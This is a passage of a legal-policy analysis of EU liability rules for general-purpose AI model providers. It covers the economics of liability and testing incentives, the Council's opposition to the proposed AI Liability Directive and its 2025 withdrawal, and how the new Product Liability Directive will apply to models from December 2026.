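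Under fault-based liability, a provider that runs the required test owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The effect on testing depends on how courts treat causation. If a careless provider pays only for accidents the test would have prevented, the result is the same as before, and testing saves the provider money only once victims recover 80% of their losses. If the court presumes causation and the provider cannot rebut the presumption, the provider pays for all the accidents that happen when it skips the test, which cost an average of EUR 5 million a year. Testing then saves it money once victims recover 40%.

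A presumption of causation can therefore encourage testing as well as help victims. But it can also make the provider pay for harm it did not cause, since half of the accidents in this example would have happened despite the test. It can also lead to excessive testing. If courts demanded a more expensive test, costing EUR 4 million for the same benefit, a provider facing 90% recovery would run it to avoid an expected EUR 4.5 million in compensation, even though the test would prevent only EUR 2.5 million of harm. The right to rebut the presumption limits both problems if the provider can show which accidents the test would have missed.

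Liability also affects whether a company releases a model at all. Hacker, following the economist Steven Shavell, argued that strict liability has an advantage over fault here. Suppose the model earns the provider EUR 4 million a year before the cost of the test and, even with the test, causes an average of EUR 2.5 million of harm a year. Under a fault rule, the provider pays EUR 2 million for the test and keeps the other EUR 2 million. Under strict liability with full recovery, it also pays for the remaining harm. Its total cost is then EUR 4.5 million, more than the model earns, so it does better not to release the model. Fernandez relied on the same argument, comparing AI with driving, for which most countries impose strict liability because careful drivers cause accidents too.

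Withholding the model would be right if the provider's earnings were its only benefit, but customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If they gained another EUR 3 million a year, the model would be worth EUR 7 million to society against costs of EUR 4.5 million, and strict liability would keep a useful product off the market. This objection matters most for general-purpose models, because much of their value goes to the companies and people who build on them.

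The weakest assumption is that anyone knows the figures. In *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, Nannini (2025) cites Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi's finding that liability rules have to allow for courts that cannot observe how careful a company was, how risky its activity is or what the activity is worth. Under a fault rule, a court has to judge whether the company was careful enough, while strict liability leaves the provider, which usually has better information, to work out how much care to take. But no one can estimate the yearly chance of a rare AI disaster with much confidence, so the provider's calculation may also be badly wrong.

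### Small firms and open release

Opponents of stricter liability worry that it will drive smaller companies out. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels trade and economic policy think tank ECIPE, found that even a small rise in perceived legal risk would significantly reduce the output of technology-intensive industries. The finding concerns changes to the product liability rules, and its measures of risk reflect many kinds of legal uncertainty. It supports the general point that legal uncertainty reduces output, but provides less evidence about whether a clear liability rule for model providers would increase or reduce that uncertainty.

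Nannini argues nearly the opposite. Complying with different rules in 27 countries is a fixed cost that a large American company can afford more easily than a European start-up, so common liability rules could help small firms even if they also help claimants. The benefit depends on how uniform the rules are, and the proposed directive would have removed only some of the differences because it let member states keep rules that were more generous to claimants.

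The effect on small firms also depends on whether they train their own models. Most European companies in this market build on other firms' models, and Fernandez counted only two European developers of general-purpose models in 2023, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Liability for model providers would help a software firm that now faces a victim's claim alone, but it would burden a small company that trains its own models. Hacker's paper proposed subsidised insurance and lighter rules for such companies, and his study for Parliament discussed exempting them from liability. An exemption would shift the loss from the firm to someone else, possibly the victim.

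Open release is harder to deal with because, once the parameters are public, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Fernandez saw this as a reason to include open models, commercial or not, with possible exceptions for purely academic use, since a developer who can't correct a mistake later should be especially careful before release.

Hacker feared that AI Act duties and liability together would deter open-source developers too much. He wanted to copy the exception in the product liability proposal for software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay damages from, while others may benefit greatly from its work. But a victim loses just as much when the model is free. Fernandez also objected that companies use the label "open source" loosely and could exploit an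 exemption for it.

A fault-based rule would reduce the conflict. An academic group that had taken reasonable care would not be liable if a stranger removed its model's safeguards and misused the model, but a large company might well be at fault if it published a powerful model without testing how easily people could remove the safeguards.

### Contract clauses that limit liability

Contracts between companies can undo much of what liability law is meant to achieve. Fernandez compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", with no guarantee of quality or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage, sometimes even when it was foreseeable. Four capped their liability at USD 200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid.

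These terms do not bind C, who never agreed to them, so she can still sue firm A. But victims often sue the company they know. If firm B were solvent and paid C her EUR 40,000, it might recover no more than USD 200 from firm A, even if the model alone caused the harm.

The effect on testing can be large. Suppose victims of the EUR 500 million harm recover 90% of their losses, but two-thirds of that money comes from software firms whose contracts prevent them from claiming it back from the model provider. The provider could have prevented the harm, but it bears only 30% of the losses and so has no financial reason to pay for the EUR 2 million test.

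There is a case for letting companies make such deals when both sides can negotiate. A software firm may accept more risk in return for a lower price, or because it can insure its own product more cheaply than the model developer could. But a start-up that accepts standard terms online cannot negotiate, and changing supplier would not have helped much when five leading developers offered similar terms. Fernandez acknowledged that such clauses are not always enforceable, but a small firm may not be able to afford to challenge them in court.

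Fernandez would have banned all contractual limits on the liability of general-purpose AI providers. Hacker's study suggested a narrower ban, which would void a clause if it removed or significantly weakened a downstream company's right to claim from the companies above it in the supply chain. This would protect the downstream company while leaving companies free to agree on price, service and support. The European Commission had considered contractual limits on liability in its 2022 impact assessment and decided not to harmonise the national rules on them.

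Model contract terms would be a milder solution. Linklaters reports that Hacker wanted the Commission to draft terms for dividing AI liability, as EU law already requires it to do for data sharing. Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the AI Office may also recommend voluntary terms between the providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that a community of public buyers has produced model clauses for AI, with support from the Commission. Public authorities buy enough to insist on such terms, but a large model provider may refuse them to a small software company.

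### Insurance and losses too large to pay

Insurance lets a provider exchange a small chance of a very large bill for a regular premium. It also makes victims more likely to receive compensation. But an insured provider has less reason to pay for a test unless the insurer checks whether it ran one. The provider has the same incentive to test as under direct liability if testing lowers its premium by EUR 2.25 million, but testing saves it nothing if the premium stays the same.

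Insurance policies usually exclude gross negligence, and Hacker relied on this to keep insured companies careful. A provider that skipped a legally required test might lose its cover. That risk gives providers a reason to run the tests, but a provider's loss of cover could leave the victims of an accident dependent on whatever money it has.

Hacker also proposed capping strict liability to make the risk easier to insure. A low cap would weaken the provider's incentive to test. If liability for the EUR 500 million harm were capped at EUR 100 million, the test would save the provider at most EUR 0.5 million a year, so the provider would skip it even if every victim won in court.

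A provider's limited wealth has the same effect as a cap. A company with EUR 200 million in assets and no insurance cannot lose more than those assets, so the test is worth no more than EUR 1 million to it. Liability alone would justify the test only if the company had at least EUR 400 million in assets. The largest developers could pay for the harm in this example, but a cyberattack that disabled hospitals and power grids across several countries could cost more than any of them could pay.

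Hacker suggested a compensation fund for damage from defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time. Product liability law generally excuses the manufacturer in such cases, and the victim bears the loss. He argued that a fund would not make companies less careful, because more care would not have revealed the defect. With general-purpose models, the parties would often dispute whether further testing could have revealed the defect, and the developer would have a strong incentive to say that it could not.

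The EU could use a similar fund for losses that exceed a provider's assets, but the argument about incentives would no longer hold, because more care might have prevented some of those losses. The EU would therefore have to charge riskier developers more, or rely on the AI Office to make sure they test their models before release.

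## 2024 to 2025: opposition in the Council and the withdrawal of the directive

Hacker's recommendation to bring general-purpose models into the directive could become law only if Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both agreed. By June 2024 several governments doubted that the directive was worth pursuing. Hungary, which was about to take over the Council's rotating presidency, did not expect a common position soon, according to Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*. A summary on the legal database Lexis+ names France and the Netherlands as particularly sceptical. The sceptical governments thought the new Product Liability Directive and existing national law might already be enough.

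### What the governments wrote in October 2024

In September 2024 Hungary asked EU governments for written comments on Articles 3 and 4. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects replies from 14 of the 27.

Only France discussed providers of models with systemic risk. It noted that the AI Act now imposed substantial duties on them and questioned the relevance of a directive that did not cover them. It also suggested considering how the presumption of causation should work if they breached Article 55(1). But France wanted the negotiations to stop, so it was citing the omission as an argument against the proposal rather than asking for the directive to cover these providers.

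Denmark mentioned models in passing, writing that the AI Act's transparency rules for systems and models would make a victim's task easier. This is doubtful for models, because victims can see very little of that information. Denmark also wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, which would have excluded C, who lost EUR 40,000 through a payment assistant.

France argued that its own law could already deal with AI. A French judge can order a company to hand over documents before any lawsuit, if the applicant has a legitimate reason, and can presume a causal link. Victims could also use the new product liability rules. A judge can order documents whether or not an AI system is high-risk, so under French law C could at least try to get firm A's test records.

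She would have a harder time elsewhere. Belgium told the Council that it has no procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit, and Austria generally does not allow this. Lithuanian courts can order disclosure only after the claimant has sued. In Finland, a victim who sues the wrong company has to pay that company's legal costs and cannot recover them from the right one. The bank's customer would run this risk, because she cannot tell whether the error came from the model or from the tool built on it. The argument that national law is enough is therefore much stronger for France than for the EU as a whole.

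Some critics thought the proposal did too little for victims. The Netherlands supported its aims and the idea of a presumption, but thought the conditions were so demanding that Dutch claimants would be worse off than before. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed after the software recognised it. Under Article 4(1), the owner would have to prove that the software's output caused the accident, but she cannot see whether it did. The Dutch government wanted the presumption to run all the way from the defendant's fault to the damage.

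Belgium and Austria also thought the rules too complicated for the small benefit they offered. Belgium objected to the protective-purpose condition because, under Belgian law, breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault regardless of whom the rule was meant to protect. A Belgian court would therefore have had little reason to ask whether Article 55 protects individuals or only society. France feared that the condition would draw judges into arguments about the theoretical purpose of each rule, much like the one the Commission's staff had begun in July over Article 55.

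Italy could accept a presumption as long as it did not amount to strict liability, but expected the low threshold for disclosure to attract unfounded claims. Finland strongly opposed any disclosure before a lawsuit. Sweden wanted the presumptions removed because its judges can weigh evidence as they see fit. Czechia pointed out that nobody had experience with such cases, and worried that special fault rules for AI would lead victims to overlook Czech strict liability rules that were better for them. Croatia accepted the proposed presumption.

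Most critics agreed that the text was too complex, but they wanted incompatible changes. Sweden, and probably Italy, would not have accepted a presumption broad enough for the Netherlands.

### The Hungarian presidency's shorter Article 4

Hungary tried to rescue the file with a discussion paper dated 25 October, for a meeting on 11 November. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table*, reported that France was leading an attempt to stop the directive and that the Hungarians hoped to revive interest in it. The paper, which has the same title as the collected comments (Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024)), would have removed most of Article 4:

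- the reference to a duty of care, and so presumably the requirement that the duty be directly intended to protect against the damage;
- the test of whether the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the separate lists of breaches for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, with all references to duties in the AI Act;
- the exception for cases where the claimant could get enough evidence, and the extra condition for systems that were not high-risk.

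A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output caused the damage. The presumption would have worked as before.

The paper does not mention general-purpose models, but the change would have helped people suing the providers of these models. If C proved that firm A was at fault for skipping its tests, the court would have presumed that the fault affected the assistant, and she would not have had to show that causation was excessively difficult to prove. National law would have determined whether skipping the tests was a fault towards her. In Germany she would still have had to argue that Article 55 protects people against financial loss.

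Without the "reasonably likely" test, the proposal could have required a company to disprove even a far-fetched link between its fault and the output. This was close to the disguised strict liability that Italy had warned about.

C would also still have had trouble obtaining evidence. The paper asked whether Article 3 should follow the wording of the Product Liability Directive, but did not propose extending disclosure beyond high-risk systems. It also asked whether the AI Act's public database could help victims identify whom to sue. That database lists high-risk systems, so C could not have used it to find out whose model her payment assistant used.

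The paper did not persuade the governments. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that, at the meeting on 11 November, many of them saw no added value in the directive. France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal in trying to end it. Others asked whether to wait until the overlapping laws applied.

### Voss's timetable and the Commission's announcement

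Parliament continued working on the directive. On 21 January 2025 an assistant to Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of the file, published a timetable, which Stieffatre's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* summarises. Voss would consult interested parties for six weeks from 3 February and publish a draft report on 4 June. Other MEPs could propose amendments until July, and Parliament would vote in early 2026. Poland, which had taken over the Council presidency from Hungary, also wanted to continue work on the directive.

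The directive met opposition in a debate in the internal market committee a week later. The committee's rapporteur on the directive, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, said he rejected the text. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said people she had met knew of no case that existing law did not cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive. Voss defended it but, Stieffatre reported, said he would consider dropping it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states.

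On 11 February the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025. An annex, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), lists 37 pending proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months, including the AI Liability Directive at number 32. The Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It used the same wording for three other proposals on the list, including one on patents essential to technical standards, so the wording is weak evidence of any particular plan for AI.

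The announcement did not make the withdrawal final. Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that the Commission had indicated the proposal could stay if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the following year. Five of the 37 proposals on the February list do not appear on the final list of withdrawals, including a 2008 proposal on equal treatment that the Commission had described as blocked.

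On 18 February the political groups' coordinators on the internal market committee decided to keep working on liability, but the committee had no majority for the directive. Andreas Schwab, from the same party group as Voss, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and return to the issue in two years. On 20 May the committee rejected the Commission's text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The committee also called on the legal affairs committee, which was responsible for the file, to propose that Parliament reject the text.

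### Whether American pressure caused the withdrawal

On the day the Commission adopted its programme, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. The timing led to suspicions that the Commission had given in to the United States. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, spoke of pressure from "global allies" as well as from industry. Voss told IAPP that large technology companies feared being held accountable for harm and that the Commission had caved in to them.

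Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision. She told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, according to a summary of the interview in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025). An official from the Commission's justice department, however, told MEPs that the main reason was the difficulty of the file itself, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

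Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, since the Commission could hardly have drawn up a list of 37 withdrawals, with a reason for each, in response to a speech given the same day. Earlier American pressure could have played a part, but neither Benifei nor Voss offered evidence of it. The opposition in the Council is much better documented. France recalled that at a meeting in May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, most governments had expressed major reservations about continuing. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), also accepts that the United States may have influenced the decision but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

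That opposition does not fully explain the timing, because the Commission often leaves blocked proposals pending for years. Several on the February list dated from 2011 or earlier, while the AI Liability Directive was less than two and a half years old and Voss had just announced a timetable. The Commission's own politics probably explain why it acted then. *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify rules for business and that Virkkunen had pushed hard for it. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was "not fully invested in defending the file".

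People also disagreed about who would lose from the withdrawal. Nannini argues that companies will face more complexity because 27 national systems can now diverge further. Frattone thinks victims lose more than companies, since the directive dealt only with procedure and companies would have needed advice on national liability law anyway. Her argument is persuasive for the text as proposed, which would have given some claimants documents they could not otherwise get.

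### Bertolini's alternative: strict liability for one operator

Parliament's legal affairs committee had meanwhile commissioned another study, from Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law. Parliament's page for the study dates it to 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal. Bertolini wanted EU rules on AI liability but thought the proposed directive was worse than having none.

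Bertolini first objected that claimants would have to prove a great deal to get a presumption that covered only part of the causal link. He also doubted that the directive's idea of fault, the breach of a specific duty, would fit national rules under which a court examines how a person behaved. In a medical malpractice case, for example, the court assesses the doctor's conduct as a whole, and a breach of the instructions for an AI tool might be only one part of it.

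He expected national courts to find the directive so awkward that they would turn to other rules, especially existing strict liability rules. Practice would then still differ among the 27 member states despite the common law. Courts never had the chance to apply the directive, so this prediction was not tested, but the governments' comments support it to some extent. Czechia had named several strict liability rules that could cover harm from AI, and the Netherlands had said that some of its fault rules already worked almost like strict liability.

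Bertolini's more fundamental objection was to basing liability on fault. An AI system can cause harm even when everyone has been careful, and he did not think the injured person should bear that loss. He preferred to place it on whoever profits from the system, since they can insure against it and include the cost in the price.

He therefore recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, ideally in a regulation, with a single operator answerable to the victim. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. The victim would not have to work out which company in the chain had made the mistake, and would have little need for disclosure or presumptions. After paying the victim, the operator could recover the money from the companies responsible. Alternatively, he suggested holding the provider and the deployer, as defined in the AI Act, liable.

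For a model provider, the result would depend mainly on its contracts. For example, a recruitment company might build its CV-ranking tool on another firm's model. If the recruitment company is the operator and has to pay a rejected applicant EUR 20,000, it can try to recover the money from the model provider. It is better placed to do so than the applicant, because the AI Act entitles it to information about the model. But if it accepted standard terms that cap the provider's liability, it may have to bear almost the whole loss.

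A developer that sold its own recruitment tool could be the operator and would then have to compensate applicants directly. Bertolini's alternative wording could reach further, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models. A law that copied this definition might make the model's developer liable to the applicant as well. He more likely meant the provider of the high-risk system, but a legislator would have to make this clear.

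His proposal would not have helped C or the bank's customer, because neither a payment assistant nor a fraud detector is high-risk. It is narrower in this respect than the proposal in Hacker's study, which did not depend on how a model was used.

Of four options, Bertolini preferred strict liability, followed by a revised directive with a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems. He rejected withdrawal because he expected member states to pass their own laws, as Germany had done for automated driving, and companies to face more regulation as a result. He thought keeping the directive unchanged would be even worse, since it would have the same drawbacks and make a better law harder to pass later. He agreed with many of the sceptical governments that the text was poor, but wanted a much stricter replacement.

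### The formal withdrawal and the vote not to sue

The Commission approved the withdrawals on 16 July 2025 and published them in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Parliament could still ask the Court of Justice to annul the decision. It had already brought such a case over the withdrawn patents proposal, and its *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2025) lists a vote on 25 November on whether to maintain the action.

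On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend that Parliament not go to court over the AI Liability Directive, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* attributes the outcome to solid opposition from the centre-right. The large majority suggests that some supporters of liability rules also voted against suing. They may have doubted that Parliament would win. Frattone had written in May that the Court would probably uphold a withdrawal unless the Commission justified it inadequately, and the governments' written objections gave the Commission a good justification. Winning would also have done no more than revive a text that even its defenders wanted to rewrite.

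Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on whether the directive should cover providers of general-purpose models. The internal market committee rejected the proposal as a whole, and the legal affairs committee voted only on the lawsuit. The withdrawal was therefore not a decision about whether these providers should be covered. An amendment to include them would probably have been hard to pass in the Council, where Denmark wanted a narrower directive and France wanted none. But many of the governments' complaints concerned the high-risk categories and the layers of conditions in Article 4, which a separate rule for model providers would not need to include. Such a rule would now require a new proposal from the Commission.

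## From December 2026: what existing law gives people harmed by a model

Several governments that opposed the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2024 thought the new Product Liability Directive and national law might already be enough. The new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The governments' argument holds fairly well for people injured by a model, but the directive does nothing for people who only lose money, who depend on national fault rules that differ widely.

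### Who can claim, and for what

The new directive names software as a product, whether it runs on a device, over a network or as a cloud subscription. The 1985 directive did not mention software. Under the new directive, the claimant has to prove damage, a defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not fault.

Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the claim and a representative body can sue on behalf of many people. They can claim for three kinds of damage:

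- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

A freelance designer who keeps family photographs and client files on one laptop could claim for the laptop and the photographs if a defective AI agent wrecked them, but not for the client files. She also could not claim for the photographs if she could restore them from a backup at no cost.

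If a victim suffers one of these kinds of damage, compensation covers all resulting material losses, such as lost income, as well as pain and suffering where national law allows it. The EUR 500 threshold for property damage and the caps on liability disappear, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

Recital 24 states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, which rules out claims by the bank's customer and the rejected job applicant. Companies can't claim under the directive. If a defective model crashed a private hospital's computers and a patient was injured as a result, the patient could claim but the hospital could not.

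### Whether a model is a product

The directive never mentions general-purpose models. Recital 13 says that courts should treat providers of AI *systems* as manufacturers, so a model provider could argue that it makes something else. The provider could also argue that a trained model is a file of numbers and therefore information, which the same recital does not count as a product. The recital's examples of information include the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software".

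That argument is weak when the provider runs the model itself, because the recital covers software that causes damage "through its execution". It is slightly stronger for a downloadable file of parameters, but a computer runs such a file as it runs any other program. In July 2024, the European Commission's staff took the view that a model's manufacturer is liable for the model as its own product, including when another company has built it into something else. Courts don't have to follow that view, but it is the more natural reading.

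In the staff's example, an AI system built on a general-purpose model affects a smartphone's battery, which explodes and hurts someone. The victim can sue the phone's manufacturer, the AI system's manufacturer and the model provider. Under Article 8, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, made the whole product defective, and went into the product under the main manufacturer's control. A component can be intangible and need only be connected to the product, so a model the phone reaches over the internet should qualify. The victim can recover full compensation from any company that is liable.

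The companies then divide the cost of compensation among themselves under national law. A contract cannot limit what the victim receives, but it may limit what one company can claim from another. The directive expressly allows a software maker to obtain a waiver of such claims only if it is a micro or small enterprise. This suggests that a large model provider cannot use its standard terms to pass the whole loss to a customer, though the directive does not expressly prohibit it.

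Liability for harmful advice is less certain. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a case in which a reader was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper column. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the paper. The provider of a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would cite this judgment. The victim could answer that a newspaper only carries someone's advice, whereas the software produces it.

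### How a court decides whether a model is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge expected safety from the standpoint of the public at large and take into account careless but foreseeable use. A product is not defective merely because it works badly, since the test concerns danger to health and property.

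A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, and under Recital 31 manufacturers cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Disclosing a weakness in a model card would therefore protect a developer less in a product claim than in a dispute over fault. A developer also cannot defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the harmful behaviour. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after release, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to behave unexpectedly remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

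The directive gives no figure or method for deciding how often a language model may go wrong before it counts as defective, for example whether one dangerous answer in ten million conversations is enough. Under the directive, a better product on the market also does not by itself prove a defect, so a victim cannot win just by showing that the developer's next model answers safely.

The first successful claim over a model could make later ones much easier. Recital 30 would let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses essentially the same product, though the software around it may differ. Member states must also publish their appeal courts' final judgments, which LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) says could lead to follow-on claims.

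### Whether a breach of Article 55 shows a defect

A product claim does not require fault, but a breach of the AI Act could help to prove a defect. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered".

This raises the dispute over protective purpose again, but in a milder form because it omits the word "directly", which the proposed AI Liability Directive used.

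The larger obstacle is that the *product* itself must fail to comply, whereas Article 55 mostly regulates the provider's conduct. Whether a provider ran the tests does not determine whether its model is safe. The directive's example of non-compliance is a missing feature: a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. The duties to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against attack come closest to this example because they affect the model itself. A court could reasonably apply the presumption when safeguards are missing but not when tests are.

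Even then, the missing tests would matter. Article 7 requires the court to consider all the circumstances, including relevant safety requirements and any intervention by an authority. The court would therefore have to consider any AI Office order to restrict the model, although the order would not create a presumption. A provider that never tested its model would also have no test results to rebut a presumption that arose on other grounds.

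A provider could follow the Code of Practice in every detail and still be liable for a defective model. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but safety testing will rarely cause a defect.

### Getting evidence and using the presumptions

A claimant who has sued and made the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The Product Liability Directive does not limit this to high-risk systems, as the proposed AI Liability Directive would have, so the phone's owner could ask for the model provider's test records. The court can make the company compile documents from the material it holds and present them in a form the claimant can understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

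The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. If the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

For AI, the most useful presumption is in Article 10(4). It applies where, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both. She then only has to show that what she cannot prove is *likely*. She does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. In the smartphone case, the owner might show that the AI system controlled the battery, that other phones with the same system had overheated, and that her expert could not find out why. The provider could still rebut the presumption.

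For physical injury, the Product Liability Directive gives victims more than the withdrawn AI Liability Directive proposal would have. That proposal required fault, and its presumption of causation covered only the link between the fault and the AI's output. The Product Liability Directive's presumptions can cover both the defect and its link to the damage.

How much these rules help will depend partly on the country. The directive forbids member states to set stricter or more lenient rules unless it says otherwise, but leaves terms such as "excessive difficulties" undefined. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which favours claimants. Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, according to Jones Day.

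Germany has gone further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that a German court will also be able to order disclosure from outsiders to the lawsuit, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities. Someone who sues only the phone's manufacturer could therefore ask for the model provider's records. But an outsider may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and refusing does not create a presumption of defect. A claimant who suspects that the model is defective therefore has reason to sue its provider as well.

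German courts can also have an expert examine source code or training data, and show the material to the other side's lawyers but not to the other side itself. The courts probably could not compel the AI Office to open its files, since the office is part of the European Commission and not a German authority.

### The provider's defences

A provider is not liable if it proves that it never placed the model on the market, which could matter for harm caused during pre-release testing. Manufacturers can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from a failure to supply a necessary safety update. A company that runs its model in the cloud keeps that control for as long as it offers the model.

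The maker of a component has its own defence: it is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. A model provider would raise this defence if a software firm had given the model dangerous powers without adding any checks. The defence should fail if the model would have been unsafe in any sensibly designed product.

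If a criminal exploits a weakness that makes a product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The victim's own carelessness can reduce that compensation, for instance if she ignored a security update.

Under the most controversial defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge does not matter, so a developer could not plead ignorance of a type of attack that researchers had already published, even if its staff had never heard of it.

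For a cloud model, the relevant time includes the whole period in which the provider controls it. If researchers discover a new way to manipulate the model a year after release, the provider can rely on the defence for harm before the discovery but probably not for harm long afterwards. The provider therefore has a reason to follow new research and fix old models. The defence is more useful to a developer that has released its model's parameters for download and does not control the copies.

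Some victims will not face this defence, because member states can keep existing rules that exclude it or, under stricter conditions, introduce new ones. Jones Day found in June 2026 that Finland's draft law left it out, while the Swedish and German drafts kept it to make insurance prices predictable and preserve incentives to innovate. The Bundestag later changed only the provision on disclosure, so the German Act keeps the defence.

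### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model without charging for it or collecting users' data in return is therefore exempt, even if it uploads the model to a public repository.

A company cannot rely on the exception just because its model is free, since the directive treats free supply as commercial if it has a business character. A developer that gives away its model's parameters to attract customers to its paid cloud service would struggle to show that it acted outside its business. Some models described as open may also fail to meet the directive's description of open-source software, which people must be free to use, modify and redistribute. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, has required companies with more than 700 million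 monthly users to ask permission.

If firm B builds a commercial product on the university's model, firm B, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. The injured person can still claim compensation from firm B, unless it is insolvent. The exception also covers models with systemic risk. A non-commercial developer of such a model would have to test it under Article 55 of the AI Act, but would owe no compensation under the Product Liability Directive if the model injured someone.

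### Models already on the market

Most models in use at the start of 2027 will fall outside the directive because their providers released them before the cut-off. The 1985 rules still apply to them, but those rules lack the new provisions on disclosure and presumptions, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software. DLA Piper expects the old and new regimes to run side by side for about ten years (*Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The old regime should lose importance sooner for AI, because developers replace their models often.

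An older model comes under the new rules if someone substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. An update that let a chatbot make purchases might qualify, while a routine correction would not.

It is less clear what happens when a firm builds a new product on an old model. Suppose firm A released a model in 2025 and firm B uses it in an assistant launched in March 2027. Firm B comes under the new rules because the assistant is a new product. An injured user would argue that firm A does too, because Article 8 makes it liable for its part in a defective product. Firm A would reply that it released its own product before the new rules applied. The problem is smaller with physical parts, because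 EU product law applies to each item separately, so a part made in 2027 counts as new even if the design is old. A cloud model has no separate items, and the directive does not specify which date counts.

### Which countries are ready

Member states must adopt national rules by 9 December 2026, and at least four have done so. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary passed its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany published its Act on 27 October. Reed Smith listed eleven other countries with draft laws, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland.

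In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted 13 countries without significant progress, including France and Spain. Ireland's government has said it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

In a parliamentary question of December 2025, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, Houlié asked the French government when it would present a bill to transpose the directive. Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* records a bill of 25 November 2026 that adapts French law to a range of EU rules. Even if the bill covers this directive, Parliament could hardly pass it in two weeks.

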